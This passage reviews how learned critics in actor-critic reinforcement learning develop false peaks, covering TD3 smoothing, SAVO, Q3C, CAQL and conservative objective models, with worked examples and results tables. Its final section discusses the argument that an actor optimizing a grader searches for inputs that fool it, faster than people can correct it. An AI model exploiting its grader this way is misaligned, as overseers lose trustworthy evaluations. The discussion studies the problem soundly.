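At a maximum, the second derivative (the action curvature) is negative, so noise lowers the average value, especially on a sharper peak. Ball and Roberts conclude that reducing this loss requires a critic that is smoother with respect to the action. They compare the effect to a penalty on the network's spectral norm, which limits how strongly its layers can amplify a change in their input.

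The formula is exact for the true hill in the worked example, where the curvature is −2 and the loss is 0.04. On the false peak the curvature is about −320, so the formula predicts a loss of 6.4, ten times the actual loss of 0.64. It works only when the noise is small compared with the width of the peak, so it fails on the narrow peaks that matter most here. The argument also has a gap, because TD3 trains its critic to match the targets, and that training loss does not reward low curvature. If the true value has a sharp peak, an accurate critic must have one too.

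Soft actor-critic comes closer to maximizing a locally averaged critic, because it trains the actor to raise the critic's average value over the actor's distribution of actions, with a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out. Ball and Roberts compared it with TD3 using matched settings and five runs per task. They found no statistically significant difference on Walker2d, Ant or Humanoid. Soft actor-critic did better on HalfCheetah, and TD3 did better on Hopper, the task where target smoothing had seemed most valuable. The two algorithms differ in other ways, and five runs can be too few to detect a moderate effect, but these results don't suggest that averaging in the actor's update brings a consistent advantage.

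### Learning the averaged landscape

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, did build an algorithm around the averaged landscape, in the same year as TD3. Their policy chooses actions from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma(s)$, which sets the size and direction of the noise. They define the smoothed action value as the average of the ordinary one over a first action drawn near $a$:

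$$\tilde Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(\tilde a \mid a, \Sigma(s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,\tilde a)\, d\tilde a.$$

This function satisfies a Bellman equation of its own, so a network can learn it by bootstrapping:

$$\tilde Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \mathcal{N}(a,\Sigma(s))}\Big[\, r(s,\tilde a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\tilde Q^{\pi}(s',\mu(s'))\big]\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $\tilde a$. The noise is now in the first action. In a one-step task the equation reduces to a Gaussian average of the reward, whereas TD3's target reduces to the unaveraged reward.

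The training procedure, called Smoothie, draws a "phantom" action $a$ near a stored action $\tilde a$ and trains the network's value at $a$ toward the target computed from what happened after $\tilde a$. This spreads each observed outcome over the surrounding actions. An exact version would give more weight to actions that are rare in the buffer. Nachum and colleagues left this weighting out and assumed that the buffer covers the actions almost evenly in each state. That is a strong assumption when the data come from a policy that concentrates on a narrow range of actions.

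Smoothie also learns how much noise to use. The paper proves that

$$\frac{\partial \tilde Q^{\pi}(s,a)}{\partial \Sigma(s)} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 \tilde Q^{\pi}(s,a)}{\partial a^2}.$$

The noise therefore shrinks where the averaged landscape curves downward, as at a peak, and grows where it curves upward, as in a valley between peaks.

Nachum and colleagues showed this in a one-step task with one action dimension and two bumps in the reward, starting the policy at the lower one. DDPG moved a little and then got stuck, even though it explored widely enough for its critic to represent the higher bump. Smoothie reached the higher bump, and its noise shrank, grew and shrank again as it did so. The lower bump was a real local maximum of the reward, so the experiment shows that averaging the landscape can help an actor escape a local maximum, but it doesn't test whether averaging removes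 false peaks.

Smoothie's network approximates the average of the true action value, but it can have errors of its own, including false peaks. Phantom actions give it training points between the stored actions, which should help close to the data, but nothing averages out the errors that remain. Nachum and colleagues also describe a two-network version, which first learns an ordinary critic and then trains a second network to match that critic's local averages. This version would shrink a false peak in the first critic, as in the worked example. They chose the single network for their experiments because it was simpler.

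They also remark that smoothing can remove local minima but can't add any. This holds for a single action dimension, but with two or more, Gaussian averaging can create new extrema. For example, an actor may be able to climb from a low hill to a higher one along a narrow ridge, but averaging lowers the ridge more than the hills and can leave the low hill as a separate maximum.

Smoothie matched or beat DDPG on every task in a set of standard benchmarks, with six runs per task and tuned settings for both methods. It roughly doubled the average reward on Hopper and clearly improved it on Walker2d and Humanoid. But Smoothie also penalizes large changes to the policy, and the authors found that this penalty alone made a significant difference on Hopper and Humanoid. The benchmarks therefore support the algorithm as a whole but don't show how much the averaged landscape contributed.

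### Smoothing in current algorithms

Researchers still use TD3's noise, often with its original settings. *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics* (2025) uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped at 0.5. Recent tests of whether the noise still helps are much harder to find.

In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) adapted TD3 to large numbers of parallel simulations and used it to train a controller for a full-size humanoid robot. They tested eight design choices with three runs each, including the minimum of two critics and the size of the exploration noise, but did not report a test of target policy smoothing. An implementation of FastTD3 in the software package UniLab keeps the smoothing, with default noise of 0.1 clipped at 0.2. In the worked example, averaging with a standard deviation of 0.1 did not stop the false peak from being the greedy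 action.

*A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and Gill, 2026) compares training with and without the smoothing noise, using an older kind of actor-critic algorithm to control the orientation of a simulated spacecraft. The plotted surface has a very sharp, narrow peak without smoothing and is rounder with it. But the surface is the critic's loss as a function of the network's weights, so a peak means that certain weights fit the targets badly. The plot doesn't show whether the critic overrates some action. The controller also failed in both versions, with its torques stuck near their limits, so the comparison shows no gain in control from smoothing.

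*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested Gaussian noise around the recorded actions in a fixed dataset. On locomotion tasks, this did slightly worse than implicit Q-learning (IQL), an established method for such datasets. The paper's explanation is that recorded actions, unlike an actor's outputs, have not drifted toward the critic's local maxima, so their values need no smoothing. Random noise can also replace a good recorded action with a worse one, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

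Network design may matter more than any of this. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) found that layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer, reduced overestimation more than techniques designed for that purpose. In networks with such general-purpose regularization, adding a technique aimed specifically at the critic often made performance significantly worse. Seo and colleagues found that taking the minimum of two critics, as TD3 does, still generally helped in networks without layer normalization. The benefit of taking the minimum therefore depends on the network, and the same may be true of smoothing. The 28% drop on Hopper comes from networks with two hidden layers and no layer normalization, so it may not carry over to current critics.

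## Restricted locomotion: when the many peaks are real

Smoothing can do harm when a task's true action value has many narrow peaks. Jain and colleagues built tasks of this kind by disabling parts of the action space of familiar simulated robots. They then trained several actors on the same critic, so that if one stopped at a low peak, another might find a higher one.

### How a restriction creates peaks

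Jain and colleagues modified four standard simulations: Hopper, Walker2d, Inverted Pendulum (a cart that balances one pole) and Inverted Double Pendulum (a cart that balances two). They placed hyperspheres, which are balls in any number of dimensions and intervals in one, at random positions in each action space. They tuned the sizes so that enough valid actions remained to solve the task.

An action inside any of the hyperspheres works as usual. In Hopper and Walker2d, if an action is outside all of them, the simulator applies no torque for that step, which lasts 0.008 seconds. In the pendulum tasks, it applies the action −1 instead, which pushes the cart to the left. If it applied no force in those tasks, an actor could do well just by choosing invalid actions, because applying no force is often best when the pole is upright.

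All invalid actions do the same thing to the robot, so in a given state they have essentially the same true value, and the true action landscape is flat outside the hyperspheres. Inside each hypersphere, the value varies with the action as usual, and it jumps at the boundary.

Suppose that in some state of a pendulum task the value without restrictions is $1-(a-0.1)^2$, a single smooth hill. Suppose also that the only valid actions are those from −0.9 to −0.6, from −0.3 to −0.1 and from 0.4 to 0.7. Every other action has the same effect as −1, which is worth −0.21. The restrictions turn the hill into three real peaks, with values of 0.51 at −0.6, 0.96 at −0.1 and 0.91 at 0.4. An actor at −0.6 can't climb to a better peak because the gap between them is low and flat.

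Three other tasks have large sets of discrete actions, such as recommending one of 10,000 items to a simulated user. The actor outputs a point in a space of item features, and the program selects the nearest item. All points nearest to the same item have the same value, so this landscape also consists of flat regions with real jumps between them.

### Critics of ordinary and restricted tasks

The trained critic was smooth on the ordinary Inverted Pendulum, and a single actor could reach its global maximum. On the restricted version, the critic had many local maxima, and a TD3 actor stopped at one of the lower ones.

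Hopper has three action dimensions, so Jain and colleagues sampled 10,000 actions evenly and projected them onto a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The critic for ordinary Hopper had a large region of top values with a clear path up to it, while the critic for the restricted version had more separate peaks where an actor could get stuck.

These pictures are suggestive but not conclusive. Ten thousand points in three dimensions lie roughly 0.1 apart along each axis, so a much narrower peak could fall between them. UMAP also distorts distances, and an actor may not be able to follow a path that appears in the projection. Jain and colleagues drew no conclusions about the shape of the critics for Walker2d or Ant, because projecting six or eight dimensions onto a plane loses too much information. Still, their ordinary Hopper critic looks much easier to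 climb than the noisy slices that Metz and colleagues had plotted for the same robot with a different kind of network.

The returns are consistent with the pictures, since TD3 and most of the other methods did well on the ordinary tasks but not on the restricted ones, even though the robots and rewards were the same. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025) plots TD3's critic and one with a very different structure on Inverted Pendulum. Both critics had more local maxima in the restricted version, which suggests that the extra maxima come from the task rather than from one network's structure.

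Jain and colleagues also tried resetting TD3's weights during training on a grid-maze task with discrete actions. They reset either all the weights or only the last layer, at three intervals, and no version beat ordinary TD3. If the actor had been stuck at an accidental local maximum in one particular critic, resetting the weights should sometimes have helped.

This evidence supports the limited conclusions that rugged critics do arise when the task itself is rugged, and that the critics plotted for two ordinary tasks were not rugged enough to trap an actor. It doesn't establish that every peak in a restricted critic is real, because the plots show learned values without the true ones. The experimenters know where the hyperspheres are, so they could easily check for peaks over regions of invalid actions, which must be errors because the true value there is flat. Neither group reports such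 a check.

### Several actors and a rising floor

Jain and colleagues call their method SAVO (successive actors for value optimization). With three actors, it chooses an action in four steps:

1. An ordinary actor, trained to climb the critic, proposes an action $a_0$.
2. A surrogate function raises every critic value below $Q(s,a_0)$ to that level, $\Psi_1(s,a)=\max\{Q(s,a),\,Q(s,a_0)\}$. A second actor, which receives $a_0$ as an input, trains on this surrogate and proposes $a_1$.
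3. Another surrogate raises the floor to the higher of $Q(s,a_0)$ and $Q(s,a_1)$. A third actor trains on it and proposes $a_2$.
4. The critic evaluates all three proposals, and the program takes the one with the highest value.

If the critic in the pendulum example is exact and the first actor is stuck at −0.6, the floor rises to 0.51, which removes that peak and leaves the other two. If the second actor then finds 0.4, the floor rises to 0.91. Only the actions between −0.2 and −0.1 still have values above it, so the third actor has one peak left to find.

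Jain and colleagues proved that the number of local optima can't increase from one surrogate to the next. Raising the floor leaves maxima above the new floor in place, flattens the rest, and creates no new ones. The proof applies to any function, so it covers both real and false peaks.

The exact surrogates are hard to climb in practice because their slope is zero wherever the floor covers the critic. In the example, the last surrogate is flat over 95% of the action range. SAVO therefore trains a neural network to approximate each surrogate, and the actors climb these smoother approximations. Each network learns from only two actions per state, the one the program selected and the one the corresponding actor proposed. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, which can have false peaks of their own. Such a peak may waste a proposal, but it can't by itself decide the final choice, which depends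 on the critic.

A second theorem covers a task with finitely many states and actions. According to the main text, training with this selection rule converges to the optimal policy, but the proof in the appendix shows only that training converges, possibly to a local maximum.

### What the extra actors gained

Jain and colleagues tested SAVO on the four restricted robots and the three discrete tasks, with ten runs each. They compared it with ordinary TD3, an ensemble of separate actors, random sampling around one actor's output, and two versions of Greedy Actor-Critic. They also compared it with a method that used the cross-entropy method, which samples many actions, keeps those with the highest critic values and samples again around them. SAVO had the best combined results.

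On one simulated robot task, going from the smallest version of the agent to the largest raised the return from 1,108 to 3,517. The time to choose an action nearly doubled, from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds, while memory use rose by only a tenth. Adding more actors eventually stopped helping. On the ordinary robot tasks, SAVO performed about as well as the other methods, as expected if a single actor can already find the highest peak. It also learned faster than TD3 on three tasks in which a simulated hand opens a door, swings a hammer or turns a pen. Jain and colleagues suspect that the landscapes for these hand tasks are rugged because similar movements can lead to a grasp, a miss or a drop, but they did not plot them.

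The most informative experiment removed the two additional actors from a fully trained three-actor agent. The return fell substantially, even though the critic was the same. The extra actors' proposals had higher critic values by construction, and the drop shows that they were also better in reality, at least on average, which is evidence that the peaks they reached were real. The comparison is imperfect because the critic had learned the values of the three-actor policy and the remaining actor had never had to act alone.

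Removing TD3's target noise was among the most important design choices in SAVO. When Jain and colleagues put the noise back, performance dropped, which they attribute to inaccurate values when good and bad actions lie close together. In the pendulum example, the best action, −0.1, lies at the edge of a valid interval. With TD3's usual noise, only about 35% of the perturbed actions are valid, and the average value falls from 0.96 to 0.18. The action 0.55 lies in the middle of a wider interval, and its value falls from 0.80 to 0.34, so with noise it ranks above −0.1. If the TD3 baseline kept this noise, as the standard algorithm does, part of SAVO's advantage may come from dropping it rather than from the extra actors.

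### When the highest critic value is wrong

SAVO selects among its proposals by critic value. Jain and colleagues justify this with the policy improvement theorem, which guarantees that choosing higher-valued actions does not lower the return. The theorem assumes true action values, while the program has only a learned critic. Write $e(a)=Q(s,a)-Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ for the critic's error. If the program switches from $a_0$ to a proposal $a^*$, the true value changes by

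$$Q^{\mu}(s,a^*)-Q^{\mu}(s,a_0)=\big[Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a_0)\big]-\big[e(a^*)-e(a_0)\big].$$

The selection rule ensures that the first bracket is never negative. The switch still does harm if the error grows by more than the critic's value does.

Suppose the critic in the pendulum example has a false peak of height 1.2 at the invalid action 0.9. A single actor at −0.6 never reaches it and earns 0.51. SAVO's rising floor can cover all three real peaks but not the false one, and if an actor finds the false peak, the program selects it and earns −0.21. If the false peak were only 0.8 high, the program would reject it once it had found either of the two best actions. A wider search helped in much the same way in Matheron and colleagues' deadlock, where it let the actors escape.

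SAVO is partly protected because it keeps collecting data that can correct such a peak. In the discrete tasks, it also converts each proposal to an actual item before evaluating it, so errors at points between items don't affect its choice among the proposals.

Ryu, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *CAQL*, came closer to testing the assumption directly. Their critic used units that are either off or linear in their inputs, so the whole network was piecewise linear. A mixed-integer solver can find the exact maximum of such a network by searching over the on-off patterns of its units. They trained agents with this exact maximum in the critic's targets and compared them with agents that used gradient ascent or the cross-entropy method. To keep the solver fast enough, they used small critics, with layers of 32 and 16 units, and shortened the episodes to 200 steps.

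The agents trained on six tasks, most with two or three different limits on action size. The table gives mean returns over 320 runs, ten in each of 32 settings.

| Task | Action range | Exact maximum | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ±0.25 | 293 | 211 |
| Hopper | ±1 | 352 | 252 |
| HalfCheetah | ±0.25 | 341 | 234 |
| HalfCheetah | ±0.5 | 395 | 436 |
| Ant | ±0.1 | 319 | 328 |
| Ant | ±0.25 | 362 | 389 |
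| Humanoid | ±0.1 | 327 | 235 |
| Humanoid | ±0.25 | 267 | 364 |

Using the exact maximum helped on Hopper even with the full range of actions. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, it helped with a narrow range but hurt with a wider one. With the best settings on the wider Humanoid range, it averaged 460 against 623 for gradient ascent, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors.

Ryu and colleagues suspect that the small critic could not represent the values in the harder tasks, so finding its true maximum "impedes learning". The table fits this explanation, because a wider range gives the solver more places to find an overestimate, which bootstrapping then passes to earlier states. But they did not compare the critic's estimates for the chosen actions with the true values, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

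### A critic whose maximum lies at a control point

Some critics make the search unnecessary because their mathematical form shows where the maximum is. NAF and input-convex critics do this by allowing only one hill, which can put the maximum in the wrong place, as it did for NAF in the experiment with two bumps.

Wire fitting, a method from 1993, allows many peaks. In each state, it learns a set of actions $a_1,\dots,a_N$, called control points, with values $q_1,\dots,q_N$. Every other action gets a weighted average of these values:

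$$Q(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,q_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{|a-a_i|^2+c\,(q_{\max}-q_i)},$$

where $c$ sets the amount of smoothing. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the critic is never higher than $q_{\max}$. At the control point with that value, both terms in the denominator are zero, its weight becomes infinite, and the critic equals $q_{\max}$ exactly. The program can therefore find the greedy action by comparing $N$ numbers, without an actor.

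Earlier attempts to combine wire fitting with deep networks performed poorly. Korkmaz and colleagues got better results with an algorithm called Q3C. One network proposes the control points, and another estimates each point's value from the state and the action, so identical points get identical values. The average at a given action includes only the $k$ control points with the largest weights. An extra loss term pushes the points apart because they otherwise crowd together near the limits of the action range. Without that term, the return on the BipedalWalker walking task fell from 290 to −68.

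The formula limits where the critic's highest peak can lie and how narrow it can be. If the highest control point has a single neighbour at a distance $D$ and there is little smoothing, the critic falls halfway to the neighbour's value at $D/2$. More neighbours make the peak narrower, but its width still depends on how close they are. An isolated spike much narrower than the spacing between control points can't form, whether it is true or false. Broad false peaks remain possible, since the value at a control point is itself an estimate. If the network overrates a control point enough, the maximum moves there, and the program selects it immediately.

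Korkmaz and colleagues argue that enough control points can approximate any continuous landscape. This gives little indication of how well a small number will do, and the true values in a restricted task are not continuous. Smoothing must also be slight for the critic to match the values at its lower control points. Q3C used 20 control points on most tasks and 30 on Ant. More points can represent more detail but make the function harder to learn. On ordinary tasks, Q3C scored about as well as TD3 on Hopper (3,206 against 3,113), slightly lower on HalfCheetah, and clearly lower on Walker2d (3,977 against 4,771) and Ant (3,698 against 5,168).

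Its advantage appeared on restricted tasks, two of which used smaller hyperspheres than Jain and colleagues' versions. The comparison also included RBF-DQN, which builds its critic from radial bumps but doesn't guarantee that the critic's maximum lies at the centre of a bump. The table shows average returns over ten runs.

| Method | Inverted Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 783 | 2,277 | 1,407 |
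| NAF | 910 | 4,867 | 462 |
| Original wire fitting | 386 | −2,140 | 170 |
| RBF-DQN | 862 | 2,238 | 1,641 |
| Q3C | 1,000 | 4,358 | 1,974 |

Every Q3C run reached 1,000 on Inverted Pendulum. Q3C's lead over TD3 is about 2.6 standard errors on HalfCheetah, but only about 1.1 on Hopper, which could easily be due to chance. NAF did best on HalfCheetah, although its critic can represent only one peak. A restricted action space evidently doesn't always require a critic with many peaks, and an inaccurate but simple landscape can be easier to use.

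Soft actor-critic, which has no specially structured critic, also reached Korkmaz and colleagues' target return on all three restricted tasks, though more slowly than Q3C. TD3 did not reach it on any of them. But TD3 had beaten soft actor-critic on restricted Hopper in Jain and colleagues' experiments, so which of the two does better seems to depend on details of the task or implementation.

Q3C keeps target noise and still does well on restricted tasks, whereas SAVO performed worse with it. Korkmaz and colleagues did not test Q3C without the noise or compare Q3C with SAVO, so it is unclear whether the control points make the noise less harmful or Q3C would do better without it.

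## Conservative objective models: spurious peaks treated as adversarial inputs

Q3C limits where false peaks can occur by restricting the critic's mathematical form. Another approach leaves the form unrestricted, but uses gradient ascent during training to search for false peaks and lowers the ones it finds. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

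### How a search fools a classifier

An attacker can fool an image classifier by keeping its trained weights fixed and changing the image. The attacker computes how the score of a wrong label depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. A few such steps can change the predicted label while the picture looks the same to a person.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an overview from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, traces the discovery of adversarial inputs to 2013 and notes that the best image classifiers were still vulnerable to them almost a decade later. DiffPure, a leading defense at the time, classified 74% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 43% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels.

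A linear score shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, every weight has size $w$, and an attacker may change each input by $\epsilon$. If every change raises the score, the total effect is $n\epsilon w$. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical effect is only $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon w$. With 10,000 inputs, following the gradient's sign is therefore 100 times as effective as adding random noise of the same size. Neural networks are not linear, but they often behave roughly linearly over short distances.

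An attack on one model can also work against others. The FAR.AI overview describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. It won 97% of its games, and the same style of play worked against two other strong Go programs.

### Lowering the peaks that ascent finds

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to design problems. A program receives a fixed dataset of designs $x$ with measured scores $y$, such as DNA sequences and how strongly a certain protein binds to them. It trains a network $\hat f(x)$ to predict the score, then tries to improve a design by gradient ascent on the prediction. It can't measure new designs along the way, so nothing corrects the network if the ascent reaches a design whose predicted score is too high.

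The method, COMs, adds a search for such designs to every training step:

1. The program draws a batch of designs from the dataset.
2. Starting from each design, it takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the predicted score, with the network's weights fixed. Write $x_{50}$ for the result.
3. It changes the weights to fit the measured scores, while also lowering the predictions at the end points and raising them at the original designs.
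4. It adjusts $\alpha$, which sets how strongly it lowers and raises these predictions.

The loss for the third step is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x_{50})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big).$$

The last bracket is the average improvement that the network predicts from 50 steps of ascent. If it exceeds a limit $\tau$, the program increases $\alpha$; otherwise it reduces $\alpha$. Trabucco and colleagues rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and set $\tau$ to 0.5 for continuous designs, which allows a predicted average gain of half a standard deviation. For discrete designs, $\tau$ is 2.

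After training, the program freezes the network and takes 50 steps of ascent from the best designs in the dataset. Training uses the same number of steps, and the match is meant to keep this search within the region where training has already lowered the predictions. *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model* (2023) places COMs in an older family of methods that train a network to score real data above samples generated with the network itself.

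A simplified case shows what the extra term does. If the network could set the score of every design separately, minimizing the loss for a fixed set of end points would give

$$\hat f(x)=y(x)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{p(x)}-1\right),$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the data at $x$ and $\mu(x)$ is the density of the ascents' end points there. With $\alpha=0.1$, a design where end points are 11 times as dense as data gets a score one standard deviation too low. A design in the dataset where no ascent ends gets a score 0.1 too high. Where there is no data at all, only the network's tendency to give similar designs similar scores limits how far the prediction falls.

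The extra term lowers real peaks as well as false ones. In the worked example with the false bump at 0.6, 73% of evenly spread starting points lead to the true optimum and 27% to the false peak, so the term would push down harder on the true optimum than on the false peak. Only measured scores near the true optimum would counteract this. If the best designs lie far from the data, COMs may therefore flatten the peak the search is supposed to find.

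In adversarial training of a classifier, the trainer knows the right label because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Nobody has measured the designs that COMs finds, so the program lowers their scores without knowing whether those scores are wrong. Trabucco and colleagues call the two cases "superficially similar". They also warn that making the network smoother, a common defense for classifiers, may not help if the true function is not smooth.

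"Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization" proves that with a large enough penalty weight $\alpha$, the predicted scores of the designs that gradient ascent finds are, on average, no higher than the true ones. The proof uses an idealized model of very wide networks. Because the bound holds only on average, the learned model can still badly overrate a few designs.

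### Results on design tasks

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from the Design-Bench benchmark. In two, the design is the body of a four-legged robot, Ant or D'Kitty, and in a third it is all 5,126 weights of a network that controls Hopper. The others involve superconducting materials, a fluorescent protein and two kinds of DNA sequence. For most tasks, the benchmark withholds the highest-scoring designs from the training data.

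Each method proposed 128 designs per trial. The table gives the true score of the median design, averaged over eight trials, for six of the tasks. "Plain ascent" climbs a network trained by ordinary regression, and "ensemble minimum" climbs the lowest prediction from several such networks.

| Task | Best in data | Plain ascent | Ensemble minimum | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
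| D'Kitty body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
| DNA, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.497 |
| DNA, length 50 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.608 |

COMs did far better than plain ascent on the three robot tasks, where plain ascent's typical design was much worse than the best one in the data. They did worse than plain ascent on superconductors and short DNA sequences, where plain ascent already improved on the data and their conservatism apparently limited the search.

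The paper's headline results use the best of the 128 designs instead. By that measure, COMs had a normalized average of 0.985 over the seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for the mean of an ensemble and 0.750 for plain ascent. For median designs, COMs led the next best method by only 0.590 to 0.574. The median is more relevant to an actor, which outputs one action per state and can't keep the best of 128. The two measures can differ greatly, as on the Hopper controller, where plain ascent's best design averaged 1.035 but its median design averaged 0.092.

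On the superconductor, protein and longer DNA tasks, the "true" score comes from another learned model, which was trained on more data. A design that both models score too highly therefore counts as a success. The robot tasks use simulators, and the short DNA task uses a table of measurements for every possible sequence, so the results on those tasks are more reliable.

Trabucco and colleagues also plotted the true score after each step of the final search. With ordinary regression, the score reached a good level and then fell as the ascent continued, while with COMs it stayed high. The fall is what we would expect if the search were climbing toward a false maximum, but the plot doesn't show whether that maximum is a narrow peak or a broad rise.

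COMs also needed fewer candidates than plain ascent. On the Hopper controller, they came close to their best result with 55 designs, while plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own, lower best. Larger values of $\tau$ made the search more stable on the two tasks tested, which is harder to explain because a larger $\tau$ loosens the limit on the predicted gain and should make the network less conservative.

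### Later work on the benchmark

COMs is still a standard baseline, for example in *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026). *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) adds a term based on the network's gradient norm to COMs and compares the two versions on four tasks. The best designs' scores changed by −0.7% to +0.4%, much less than the variation between runs.

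*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined whether accurate predictions outside the training data lead to better designs. Tan, Xue and colleagues trained COMs, plain ascent and three other methods eight times each, then measured the networks' errors on good designs withheld from training. The rank correlation between a low error and a high final score was only 0.23 for the D'Kitty body and −0.24 for short DNA sequences. A measure of how well each network picked out the best of the withheld designs correlated more strongly with the final score, at 0.64 for the D'Kitty body and 0.52 for the DNA sequences.

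This makes sense, because ranking the designs correctly is enough to put the maximum in the right place. But the withheld designs were all good, so neither measure directly tests whether a network overrates bad designs. That may partly explain why even the better measure predicted the outcome only moderately well.

### From designs to actions

Actor-critic learning resembles the design problem because both use gradients to search for inputs that maximize a learned score, which can be badly wrong far from its data. Trabucco and colleagues based their penalty on a similar penalty for critic values in offline reinforcement learning. However, the comparison with adversarial examples fails in several ways.

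An attack on a classifier usually has to stay within a small distance of a real image so that the right answer doesn't change. An actor can move anywhere in the action range, and it may need to move far to find the best action. A label that flips when the picture looks the same is almost always an error, but a jump in a critic can be correct, as in the restricted robot tasks.

An attacker can also run a separate search for each image, as COMs does for each design, but an actor uses the same weights in every state, so its update averages the critic's slopes over many states. Suppose ten states have the true value from the worked example, and the actor must output the same action in all of them. If the critic has the false bump in only one state, the bump's greatest upward slope, averaged over the ten states, is about 0.97. The true hill slopes downward by 1.10 at that point, so the averaged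 landscape has no false peak and the actor passes the bump. If two states have the bump, the averaged slope is 1.94, which is enough to create a false peak. A real actor can output different actions in different states, so it has more freedom than the actor in this example, but less than a separate search in every state. False peaks that appear at similar actions in many states should therefore be more dangerous than isolated ones.

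The critic also keeps changing during training, and each actor update is a small step, so a false peak does harm only if it lasts long enough for the actor to approach it. COMs changes its network during training too, but it starts each new ascent from the data. An actor continues from its current weights, so a false peak can affect where it goes even after the peak has disappeared.

Bootstrapping makes false peaks more harmful in a critic than in a design model. COMs fits measured scores, which stay the same even when the network is wrong elsewhere. A critic is trained on targets that include its own estimates at later states, so its errors spread to earlier states. A penalty that makes the critic undervalue a good action at one state can also cause errors at earlier states in this way.

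### Random noise and shared errors

Gradients find adversarial examples easily, while random noise rarely does. The usual reason for expecting the same of spurious peaks is much weaker for critics over a few motor torques. In the linear estimate above, the gradient's advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 72 for the 5,126 weights of the Hopper controller but only 2.4 for the six action dimensions of HalfCheetah.

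The experiments on critics don't show the same pattern either. In Matheron and colleagues' deadlock, random sampling found the critic's highest values when the gradient did not, although those values were correct. In Ryu and colleagues' tests, the exact maximum sometimes did worse than gradient ascent. If overestimates explain this, a complete search found errors that the gradient missed. Neither experiment compared how often gradients and random noise lead to false peaks, so they are evidence against the assumption but don't disprove it.

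The evidence on shared errors is also indirect. TD3 takes the minimum of two critics, which could not reduce overestimation if both made exactly the same errors. But the minimum lowers the estimate wherever the critics disagree, whether or not there is a peak. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lower estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the truth. The reduction in overestimation therefore doesn't show whether the two critics have false peaks at the same actions.

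Trabucco and colleagues' experiments suggest that design models in an ensemble share some errors. Taking the minimum of several networks' predictions should remove a false peak that appears in only one of them. Doing so raised the median score for the D'Kitty body from 0.509 to 0.746, but only from 0.134 to 0.185 for the Ant body, where COMs reached 0.519. Networks trained on the same data apparently overrate many of the same Ant bodies. A direct test for shared errors in critics would be to find an action by maximizing one critic's value, evaluate it with a separately trained critic, and compare both values with the real return.

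### Can retraining keep up with the actor?

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that if an actor's only aim is a high score from a grader, it will search for inputs that fool the grader, and that a wider search makes this worse. Turner doubts that even a smarter grader could withstand a capable actor. The argument concerns agents that search for highly graded plans, not every network trained with a grader, but DDPG's actor is close to such an agent because it learns only from the critic's slope. One reply is that the grader only needs to be accurate near the actor's current proposals, provided people keep judging those proposals and retraining the grader on their judgments. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that such feedback helps, but warns that the actor may exploit the grader faster than people can correct it.

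*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reply some mathematical support by reviewing proofs that low average error is not enough for optimization. For one class of functions with a single valley and values between 0 and 1, a program can learn to predict values accurately on average, yet no reasonable number of samples guarantees finding a point whose value is much closer than 1/2 to the minimum.

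They then prove that accuracy along the search's own path is enough in some settings. Suppose a program minimizes such a function by gradient descent in a region of diameter $D$, and the true slope never exceeds $G$. If the learned slope is wrong by at most $\zeta$ at every point the search visits, then after $T$ steps the average of those points has a value within

$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt{T}}+\zeta D$$

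of the minimum. The same bound applies to maximizing a function with a single hill, such as the $1-a^2$ of the worked example. There $D$ is 2, so a slope error of 0.05 along the path costs at most 0.1 in the long run, however wrong the slope is elsewhere. The theorem doesn't cover true landscapes with several peaks. A program with a fixed dataset also can't verify the condition, because it doesn't know the true slopes along the path.

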